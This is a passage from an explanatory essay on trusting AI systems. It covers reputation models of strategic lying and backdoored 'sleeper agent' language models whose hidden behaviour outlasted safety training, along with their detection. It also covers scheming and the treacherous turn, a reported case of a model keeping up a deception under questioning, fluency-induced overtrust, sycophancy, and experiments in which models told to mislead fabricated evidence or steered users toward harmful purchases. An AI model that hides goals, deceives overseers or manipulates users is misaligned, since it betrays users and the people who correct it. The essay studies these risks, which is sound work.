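Sobel's main result is that an enemy can gain by behaving like a friend. It builds credibility by giving accurate, valuable information, then lies when the stakes justify losing that credibility. In a simplified example, suppose a dishonest financial adviser could earn £1,000 by lying about a deal today, after which the client would never listen again. A lie about a deal next year would earn £50,000. Waiting is worthwhile if the adviser has more than a 2% chance of still having the client then. A trial period with low stakes would therefore reveal very little about this adviser.

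In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) worked through a related game in which a board fills the same post five times in a row. A safe candidate always gives the board 0.5 points. A riskier candidate gives it 1 point if she follows the board's preferred policy and nothing if she follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she shares its views. For a single term it would choose the safe candidate, but over five terms it starts with the riskier one.

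Suppose she secretly opposes the board. In office, she gets 3 points a term for following her own policy and 2 for following the board's. Out of office, she gets 1 point a term for following her own policy. If she reveals her views immediately, she gets 3 points in the first term and 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 7. If she instead follows the board's policy for three terms, chooses at random in the fourth, and follows her own policy in the fifth, she gets 10 points on average.

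The board learns nothing about her from the first three terms, because she would have behaved well whether she shared its views or secretly opposed them. It still puts the chance that she shares them at one in three. In the fourth term, a secret opponent might already have defected, so her good behaviour raises that chance to one half.

The board expects about 4.2 points over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from always hiring the safe candidate. An enemy that has a reason to seem trustworthy can do useful work. But every term in this game has the same stakes. Taking the risk would look much worse if the last term mattered far more than the others, as it might with a robot that a society had come to depend on.

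In Sobel's game, a single lie exposes the enemy. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers whose information is imperfect. A false statement could then be an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone ever being sure that the adviser is lying. Greater reliability therefore has a second benefit, because a bad result is stronger grounds for suspicion when a system rarely makes mistakes.

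Constant vigilance against betrayal could also make honest advisers less useful. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an honest adviser who worries about looking biased. For example, patients may suspect a medical assistant of favouring expensive drugs. Even if it aims only to help them, it may recommend a cheap drug when an expensive one is better, so that they will listen to its advice in future. In Morris's model, an adviser who cares enough about reputation conveys no information at all.

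### Models that responded to the year

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues experimented with language models that resembled Devitt's robot. They deliberately gave the models backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. One model wrote secure computer code when its instructions said the year was 2023, but inserted security flaws when they said it was 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that such models are especially dangerous because they can pass standard safety evaluations. It is also ordinary for a model's instructions to include the year, so the trigger would not look suspicious.

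Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could persist through training on examples of good answers, training that rewarded the answers people preferred, and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it. In some cases, adversarial training made models better at recognising their triggers, so they appeared safer but still had the backdoor.

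The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiments are evidence that such behaviour can be hard to remove, but not that it often arises by itself. They also knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked, while someone who bought such a model without knowing the trigger would see only the good behaviour.

### Looking inside the machine

The inspector needs evidence that a mimic would be less likely to produce than a sound robot. Suppose she has a method of examining the robot's internal workings that catches 90% of mimics and wrongly flags 5% of sound robots. If the method finds nothing, the probability that the robot is a mimic falls from 1.04% to 0.11%, a drop that no number of passed tests could produce. If it flags the robot, the probability is still only 16%, because sound robots are far more common than mimics, so she would need to investigate further before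 scrapping it.

Researchers have had some success with inspections of this kind. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 result from a model whose behaviour depended on the stated year. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that it would correctly rank a random case of the hidden behaviour against a random case of normal behaviour more than 99% of the time. However, the researchers already knew that this model had a backdoor. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods of studying a model's internal mechanisms are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

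*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a programme that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2019 to find backdoors in many kinds of AI. In one of its simulations, a wheeled robot drove to a green target and avoided a red obstacle whenever the other objects around it moved at random. If those objects moved in a particular formation, such as following close behind, the robot headed for the obstacle instead.

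The programme's teams developed two main ways of detecting backdoors. One looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and is fast but works best on small models. The other works backwards from the model to find the backdoor's trigger. It requires far more computation but was probably more successful. Detectors for image models often failed on language models, and the teams found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem because they accept so many inputs and their triggers can be very subtle.

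Less than two weeks after that report, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner uses three signs of how triggers affect a model's internal behaviour. Microsoft's team says the scanner detects backdoors reliably with few false alarms. This is progress on the problem that Reese and colleagues describe, but a clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect. Customers who can use a model only through a company's website can't run the scanner, because they don't have the parameters.

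### Trusting the people behind it

Devitt proposes relying on trustworthy regulators, makers and operating staff. Knowledge of these groups would give the inspector a different kind of evidence, which changes the starting probabilities in her calculation. If the makers' history and motives justify putting the chance of a mimic at 0.01% instead of 1%, the chance will still be about 0.01% after 300 passes. Since tests barely affect this probability, knowing who built the robot and why is more useful than running another thousand tests.

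But in Devitt's story, the makers are the traitors, and the regulators have relied on the same tests as everyone else. More groups help only if they examine different evidence. Suppose a regulator, an independent laboratory and the operating staff each have a 10% chance of missing a change in the system. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they all read the same test results, it could be as high as 10%.

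It can also be hard to establish who made a system. Reese and colleagues point out that developers depend on public data and third-party models, which no single organisation can fully vet. Devitt adds that someone might activate or change a hidden objective remotely, so approving the original version would not be enough.

Devitt acknowledges that even a trustworthy team may have too little evidence about a radically new system, and recommends adding inference to the best explanation. This would mean asking what best explains everything known about the robot, including its code and its funders' interests as well as its performance.

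Philosophers disagree about whether a good record can justify trust in a system that nobody can explain. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) recounts that Baron thinks it can if the inductive basis is sound, while Fan thinks the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson considers Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. The grue robot does not refute Baron, who could say that observations made only before the switch are not a sound basis. But an inspector cannot tell from the record alone whether her observations have this flaw, so she would still need other evidence.

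### The same doubt about people

A person can also behave well until behaving badly would benefit them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of King Lear, who asks his three daughters to declare their love before he divides his kingdom. The two who flatter him turn on him once they have power. We trust people despite this risk, so it may seem unfair to hold it against robots.

The objection is right that the possibility of betrayal is a poor reason to refuse trust, since it would also rule out every surgeon. In some ways robots are easier to check than people. An inspector can run a copy through thousands of simulated emergencies and examine its internal activity. Lear could do neither with his daughters. But we know much more about what people usually want than about what robots want, and the threat of prison deters many people who might betray us.

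Copying makes a larger difference. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 nurses, each with an independent 1.04% chance of being a traitor. It should expect about ten traitors. They would probably act at different times, so the first betrayal could put everyone on guard. If the hospital has 1,000 copies of one robot, there is a 98.96% chance that none will betray it and a 1.04% chance that they all will, perhaps on the same day. The average number of traitors is the same, but the hospital could probably survive ten traitors and might not survive 1,000.

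### By design or by accident

Anyone with enough control over a system's training can make it pass its tests and later behave differently. Hubinger and colleagues did so with language models, and Reese and colleagues found it easy to do with simulated robots. No one has a good estimate of how often people do this in secret.

Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once people can no longer stop it. The TrojAI evaluation team tried to produce such a turn through ordinary training in simple environments where the rewards favored it. It never arose by accident, though the team could easily train it in deliberately. This is some evidence against accidental turns in simple systems, but not in more capable ones that can reason about their situation.

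*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that a trained system with its own goal would have a reason to hide that goal only if it expected the threat of modification to end eventually. It might expect this without having seen it happen, because a careful reasoner gives some probability to any fact ceasing to be true. The system would then face a version of the grue puzzle, since a long history of supervision fits both permanent supervision and supervision that is about to end. If it wrongly concluded that supervision had ended, it could reveal its goal too early.

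In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a personal estimate of about 25% for the chance that standard training methods would produce AIs that perform well in training in order to gain power later, assuming that the AIs have goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. Some of the behaviour this would require has already appeared in models without a planted backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* cites tests by Apollo Research in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when questioned about it, though this is still far from concealing an aim for years.

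Simpler accidents are common. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can sometimes exploit them as if they were deliberate backdoors. Microsoft notes that "benign failures" can produce behaviour that appears normal until conditions change. A cow detector tested only in fields might pass every test and then fail on a beach. An inspector who thought to show it a cow on sand would find the fault straight away, because the detector has no secret objective.

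## Chatbots whose fluency wins trust for wrong answers

A chatbot can mislead people without any hidden aim. Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn to predict text, and they write clear, friendly prose whether or not the content is right. Readers who take good prose as a sign of knowledge will trust some answers they should reject, even if everyone who built the chatbot wanted it to be accurate.

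### Ginger instead of chemotherapy

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes people more willing to trust false health information. They told 477 American adults that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one of a set of sample prompts. The replies came from a script in which the researchers had planted false claims. In McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Liao gives as an example the false claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

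*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, describes two versions of the assistant. The conversational version greeted participants, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The plain version did none of this. The false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds. Participants then answered questions about how much they trusted the assistant, how believable its answers were, and whether it seemed more like a person or a machine.

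In the experiment, people who used the conversational version of the chatbot trusted it more, even though it made the same false claims. This is induced trust, because a greeting is no evidence that the advice after it is good. Memory is a partial exception. A doctor who forgets what a patient just said is worse at her job, so an assistant's ability to remember is some evidence of competence. The experiment combined all these features in one version, so it is unclear which of them raised trust.

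### A weaker stereotype of machines

Liao and Sundar explain the result with the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. People who apply it have a reason to discount a machine's advice, particularly on a subject like health that seems to call for human judgement. Small talk and a good memory don't fit this stereotype, so it comes to mind less readily when a chatbot shows them. Users then doubt the chatbot less and trust it more.

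The conversational style removed a reason to doubt the assistant, but according to Век, it did not make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective. The stereotype was a poor reason for doubt, since a machine's ability to detect emotions has little to do with whether ginger treats cancer. The stereotype could also lead people to reject a curt machine that was right. Still, it offered some protection against false claims, and people who stopped applying it had no better test.

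The effect on trust is better established than this explanation. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the extra trust to a "social presence" heuristic, roughly the sense of dealing with someone instead of something. Both explanations could be true, because a machine that seems like someone probably also seems less mechanical. However, the researchers randomly assigned the assistant's style but not people's beliefs about the assistant, which they measured afterwards, so it is hard to tell which belief, if any, produced the trust.

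### The check that half of people skipped

The experiment also tested whether a fact-checking tool could undo the effect. One group had no tool, a second had to click a button to check the information before continuing, and a third could choose whether to check it. The fourth saw only a cue they could not act on, which McVerry describes as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect and Век describes as a button that did not work.

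The cue made almost no difference. People who checked the claims found them much less credible, and this was linked to lower trust in the assistant as a whole. Only 61 of the 122 people who could choose whether to check did so. Those 61 may have been more suspicious from the start, so their lower ratings don't prove that checking caused their doubts. The group that had to check provides better evidence, because its members did not choose to check.

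Liao and Sundar tested the tool only on false information. A tool that made people doubt everything would also have lowered trust, so we can't tell whether this one would improve calibration. To do that, it would need to keep people's trust in correct answers as well as reduce their trust in wrong ones.

Warnings can also fail because people don't notice them. In a German experiment, labelling a short text on nutrition as AI-generated barely changed how people rated it (Hedrih, 2026, *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*). Only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported that it mentioned a source.

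Outside experiments, people may check even less often. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked what they read and 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. At least 21 had done neither, so people who don't check an answer don't always rely on it.

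In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that whether a chatbot's answers get checked depends on the user, since some people always check and others never do. If checking is a fixed habit, a strange answer is no more likely to prompt it than a sensible one, and people who never check will miss even serious mistakes. The study also found that a warm manner made people more likely to agree with incorrect answers.

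### Fluent and wrong, or curt and right

Liao and Sundar's assistant always made false claims, so their experiment can't show whether fluency can make up for inaccuracy. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared an eloquent system that gave incorrect information with a curt one that gave correct answers. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated the two systems equally.

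Equal ratings could mean that neither wording nor accuracy mattered to readers. The university instead credits the fluent language, which would mean that good prose made up for the errors. Readers may have missed the errors, or noticed them and still liked the system. A fact-checking tool would mainly help those who missed them. Those who noticed the errors may have given high ratings without believing the false claims.

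### What models know and what readers think they know

A chatbot's prose can also leave out uncertainty that is present in the model's own probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared two kinds of confidence. Model confidence is the probability a language model assigns to its answer, a number users don't normally see. Human confidence is a reader's estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, based only on the model's explanation.

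In the experiments, 301 participants each judged answers to 40 questions. Some saw multiple-choice questions, ranging from high-school to professional level, and others saw short trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all much weaker than those available in late 2026.

Steyvers and colleagues measured calibration by grouping answers by confidence, then comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If readers were 90% confident in a group of answers and only 60% were right, the group's error would be 30 percentage points. Readers' calibration errors were much larger than the models', mainly because of overconfidence in the case of the multiple-choice questions.

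They also measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, using AUROC, as researchers did for the backdoor probe. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model and type of question | Answers correct | Score for model confidence | Score for human confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
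| GPT-4o, short answer | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The study's design may partly explain the readers' overconfidence. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so hard questions were common, and a reader with a fair idea of the models' usual accuracy could have overestimated it here. That would not explain the low scores in the last column, which depend on how readers ranked the answers, not on their overall confidence. People who thought they knew more about a topic were not clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

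In further experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their average score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the phrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

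The wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when the explanation began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". This suggests that matching the wording to the model's confidence could help. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the two matched, and found that readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

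Better calibration did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no better one, though it could still help a patient who can ask a doctor.

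### How fluency stands in for competence

It is often reasonable to judge people's knowledge by their fluency, because a person usually has to understand a subject to explain it clearly and in detail. A language model can produce such an explanation without that understanding. In Schlicker and colleagues' model of trust judgements, a cue is relevant only if it varies with the quality being judged.

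Suppose a human adviser is right 60% of the time, and explains her answer fluently 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears a fluent explanation should raise their estimate that she is right from 60% to 80%. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 60% of the time but is fluent in every answer. Its fluency gives the reader no reason to revise the 60% estimate. A reader who treats the chatbot's fluency like the adviser's will still raise the estimate to 80%, overtrusting the chatbot by 20 percentage points.

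The reader in this example overtrusts the chatbot even though nobody has tried to deceive her. Her mistake is understandable, because the rule has worked well for her with people and nothing in the chatbot's answer shows that it no longer applies. In *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, Vidotto (2026) argues that language models can seem to intend to deceive people when the real causes are training for plausible text, rewards for persuasive answers, the models' unreliability and readers' own biases. One of those biases is the "truth effect", the tendency to believe claims that are familiar or easy to take in.

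Fluency may still be useful for comparing systems, since a chatbot that writes confused sentences probably also reasons worse than one that writes well. A reader could be right to prefer the fluent system in general but wrong to treat its fluency as evidence for each particular answer. A model told to argue for a falsehood can write the same fluent prose, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that such a model could be about as persuasive as one arguing for the truth.

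### Better chatbots and higher stakes

Liao and Sundar's script was deliberately wrong, and Steyvers and colleagues used a set of questions that the models often got wrong. Real chatbots can do much better. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to build a test from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

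Greater accuracy reduces overtrust. If the chatbot in the earlier example were right 95% of the time, a reader who took its fluency as evidence would put the chance that an answer was right at 98%, only 3 points too high. But the remaining errors would be as well written as the correct answers, and someone who had read many correct answers in a row might be less inclined to check the next one.

The experiments also involved brief encounters with little at stake. Liao and Sundar's participants chose from sample prompts, so they may have had no personal interest in the answer. Someone with cancer would probably check the claim about ginger before giving up chemotherapy, though a frightened patient might want it to be true. Steyvers and colleagues told participants in the trivia experiments not to look up the answers, although a careful user would have done so.

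Longer use could weaken the effect of a chatbot's style on trust, as it weakens the effect of first impressions in Guo and Yang's model of trust as a running record. But this depends on users finding out when the system is wrong. A driver soon learns that a navigation app has sent her down a closed road, but a person who takes a useless supplement on a chatbot's advice may feel better anyway and count the advice as a success.

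### When users reward the manner

Training could make this accidental effect systematic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this might explain why models with fairly accurate internal confidence write such convincing explanations. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so models learn to produce them.

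Their other hypothesis is that once a model has committed to an answer, it simply continues with the text that fits that answer best, which is likely to be an assertive defence of it. This explanation does not involve approval. The experiments tested neither hypothesis, and both could be true. If the second is, developers could not solve the problem just by changing what they reward.

If training on approval is a cause, the problem should be worst where users are least able to notice it. A rater comparing two answers to a sum can work it out herself, so she rewards the correct one. If she can't tell which of two answers about a rare disease is right, she may pick the one that sounds more expert. Training on her choices would improve the model's arithmetic, but it would also teach the model to sound expert about rare diseases.

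Feedbagel's *Oxford study* gives more direct evidence that making a chatbot pleasant can make it less accurate. It reports that warmer chatbots were 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to support conspiracy theories, for example by casting doubt on the Apollo moon landings. If this holds generally, warmth is worse than an irrelevant cue, because it makes people more willing to agree with a system that is more often wrong. Feedbagel also mentions a Stanford study in *Science*, which found that language models were too agreeable when people asked for personal advice and even affirmed harmful behaviour.

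These results show that a chatbot can have a pleasant manner and still be inaccurate, but not that training on approval usually has this effect. Raters can reward accuracy too, and developers can use questions with known answers to check whether a model's confidence is justified. However, a rater who prefers "I am sure" to "I am not sure" regardless of the facts will still teach a model to leave out expressions of doubt.

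## Chatbots instructed to mislead

In the health experiment, researchers wrote the assistant's false claims in advance. A language model instructed to mislead can also answer each doubt as the user raises it. People would have some protection if they trusted such a model less than an honest one. Recent experiments have tested this by measuring what people believed, which options they preferred and how much they trusted the AI. These can change separately, so a person might accept a false claim without acting on it.

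### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. They then discussed the theory with a language model instructed to argue either for it or against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so a model that argued for one was usually misleading the participant.

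The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with most safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, their confidence rose to 99%.

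The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people when the model debunked a theory, but in only 7% when it promoted one. Promoting a theory more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while debunking led more of them to abandon it.

People who already trusted AI changed their views more in whichever direction the model argued, so their trust made them easier to mislead as well as to inform. Frequent AI users changed their views less.

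### Trust after a misleading conversation

Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. In the first experiment, average trust rose by 0.52 points when the model had argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it had argued against it. Participants also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said it was more collaborative and gave them more new information. They rated the two models as about equally unbiased.

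Costello and colleagues conclude that misleading people increased their trust more than correcting them did, but the evidence for this is weak. The gap was equally small in the first two experiments, and in the second it could more easily have been due to chance. The researchers had not planned the comparison. They also report a similarly small gap in the opposite direction when pooling all four experiments, which conflicts with their summary of the results.

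More significantly, trust rose in both groups. The model's honesty cannot explain the increase among people it had misled, so at least some of this trust was induced. Its arguments may not explain the increase either, because chatting with an AI about an unrelated topic might also increase trust, simply because the chat goes smoothly. The experiments had no control group to test this, because earlier work had found that such chats barely change belief in a conspiracy theory.

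The misleading model's higher ratings may come partly from the choice of topics. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so a model that argued for the theory encouraged a suspicion they already had, while one that argued against it contradicted them. They also gave all these ratings before learning that the model might have lied, so the ratings show that people failed to notice the deception, but not whether they would have forgiven it.

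### What limited the deception

The false beliefs were easy to correct. After each conversation in which the model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a second AI then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. The participant who had become 99% confident about the chemicals ended at 10%. But the correction was unusually good, because it came within minutes and the second AI had the whole transcript and the original instructions to mislead. People misled by a chatbot outside a study may never learn that it happened.

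Telling the model to be accurate also helped. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed standard GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its success in promoting the theories fell by about two thirds. It remained about as good at debunking them. Part of the improvement came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed and often argued against it instead.

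When GPT-4o did argue for a theory truthfully, it still had 64% of its earlier effect. A speaker can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which researchers call paltering. For example, a model could describe real cloud-seeding experiments without mentioning that they have nothing to do with the trails behind airliners, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence would find no errors.

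The fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined to take part in most of the rest, and participants' belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.0 points. The other three models complied at least 88% of the time. Of the claims they made for the theories, 41% were false for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. Capability alone therefore doesn't make a model resist an instruction to mislead.

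People were also more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promoting the theory had much less effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each increased the share who would post in its favour by just under 9 points, which could have been due to chance, and Gemini 3 Pro had no clear effect. Since these models had substantially changed private belief, the misled participants may have been unwilling to risk their reputations on what they had come to believe.

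### Steering people towards worse options

Bad advice about a purchase can cost someone money, whereas a false belief about a conspiracy may never affect what they do. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied bad advice with 233 people. Each participant considered three hypothetical situations, which were either financial (choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or an online clothes shop) or emotional (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work).

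Each situation came with four options, one good and three harmful. A harmful product might be a probable scam with few or no reviews, a model that exceeded the budget, or a cheap device with a costly subscription. For emotional problems, the harmful options were avoiding the problem, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, then rated them again.

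All three agents ran on GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The manipulative agent had one of the harmful options as its secret target and was told it would earn 100 points for steering the user to that option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. The third agent had the same secret aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt.

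In the table, the figures for shifts are percentages of decisions, and the other figures are percentages of participants.

| | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial:** shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
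| **Emotional:** shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Shifted to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for harmful financial shifts with the neutral agent, and 62.3% instead of 61.4% with the manipulative one.)

The secret aim had a large effect, but more than a quarter of financial decisions shifted to a harmful option even with the neutral agent, which was trying to help. Sabour and colleagues counted a change from one harmful option to another as a harmful shift, so some of the people counted were no worse off than before. The agents also changed people's preferences. In the financial tasks, the average rating of the good option rose from 6.22 to 7.22 out of 10 after a conversation with the neutral agent, and fell from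 6.41 to 5.81 after one with the manipulative agent.

Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants after the conversation how much they trusted the agent. The closest evidence is how participants described the agents. Most found even the manipulative ones helpful, and ratings for soundness and informativeness were similar across all three agents. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

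In the financial tasks, nearly three in ten participants who met the agent with psychological tactics mentioned signs of influence without being asked. Participants were also significantly less likely to call this agent helpful than the neutral one. Yet it shifted their choices about as often as the manipulative agent without these tactics did. The tactics seem to have made the manipulation easier to notice but no more effective overall, perhaps because some people noticed and resisted while others became easier to steer.

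Nobody in this experiment spent any money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with real stakes, in which 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers then asked them to commit to a position in principle, and after that to commit money. The model could change behaviour as well as beliefs, but its influence varied by subject and country. It was not consistently more successful when it used manipulative techniques more often, which fits the finding that extra tactics added little.

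Akbulut and colleagues compared the model with information cards that also favoured one side. This comparison controls for one-sided information but not for the effect of having a conversation.

### Are people gullible?

Some psychologists deny that people are gullible. Costello and colleagues, drawing on Hugo Mercier's work, set out a version of this view in which strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones do. This may be why mass persuasion is so difficult. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, so an honest model should persuade people more easily than one that defends a falsehood, even if its listeners don't know the truth beforehand.

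The conspiracy experiments contradict that conclusion, at least for average belief, but they support the premise that people respond to the quality of arguments. Participants thought the misleading model made the better case, and it lost much of its influence when it could no longer invent evidence. The weak assumption is that falsehoods are harder to defend well. A person looking for evidence for a false claim may find very little, but a language model can make up a study, quote its results and answer an objection to it within seconds. Its evidence, like its fluent prose, can therefore look good whether or not the claim is true, and the listener can't check it without leaving the conversation.

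Supplying large amounts of relevant information cannot fully explain how language models persuade people, though Costello and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Just the Facts* (2026), as evidence that it is the main way they do so. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a model reduced belief in theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk soon after each event, even though it did not have extensive facts with which to correct people.

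The results of the financial tasks are harder to explain as participants carefully weighing arguments. Participants could see the user's budget and requirements, so they didn't need outside evidence to notice that a product cost too much. Many still came to prefer a harmful option. One tactic was to present a drawback as a benefit, such as calling a higher price an investment in oneself. But participants were choosing for an imaginary customer, so they had little reason to examine the argument closely, and people spending their own money might be harder to convince.

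Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the defence more directly. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the main comparison, the adviser was an AI that argued for either the right answer in all of the first four discussions or the wrong answer in all four. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion.

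Without this feedback, people did not become more wary of an AI that was always wrong. In one experiment, the fifth question was one they felt unsure about, and 89% adopted that AI's answer, compared with 90% for the AI that had always been right. In another, the fifth question was one they had answered correctly and confidently. The AI that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of them to give up the right answer, compared with 38% for the AI that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%.

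These people adopted the AI's answer 42% of the time after a conversation but only 17% of the time when it gave no argument, so they were not simply deferring to a machine. Jones and colleagues estimate that people resisted false claims better than true ones by about 17 percentage points when they were 90% confident of their original answer, and by almost nothing when they were 50% confident. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and people are likely to ask a chatbot about things they don't know.

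A capable model may also weaken whatever advantage the truth has in persuasion. In the last experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, while GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%. The experiment was too small to establish that the truth helped humans more than it helped GPT-5, but human advisers had particular trouble defending claims they believed to be false. An instruction to lie doesn't seem to hamper a language model in the same way.

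People can reject bad arguments, but a capable model gives them few to reject. The feedback results suggest that people would benefit more from finding out when the model had been wrong than from thinking harder, which is what calling them gullible would suggest they need.

### Noticing errors without suspecting a lie

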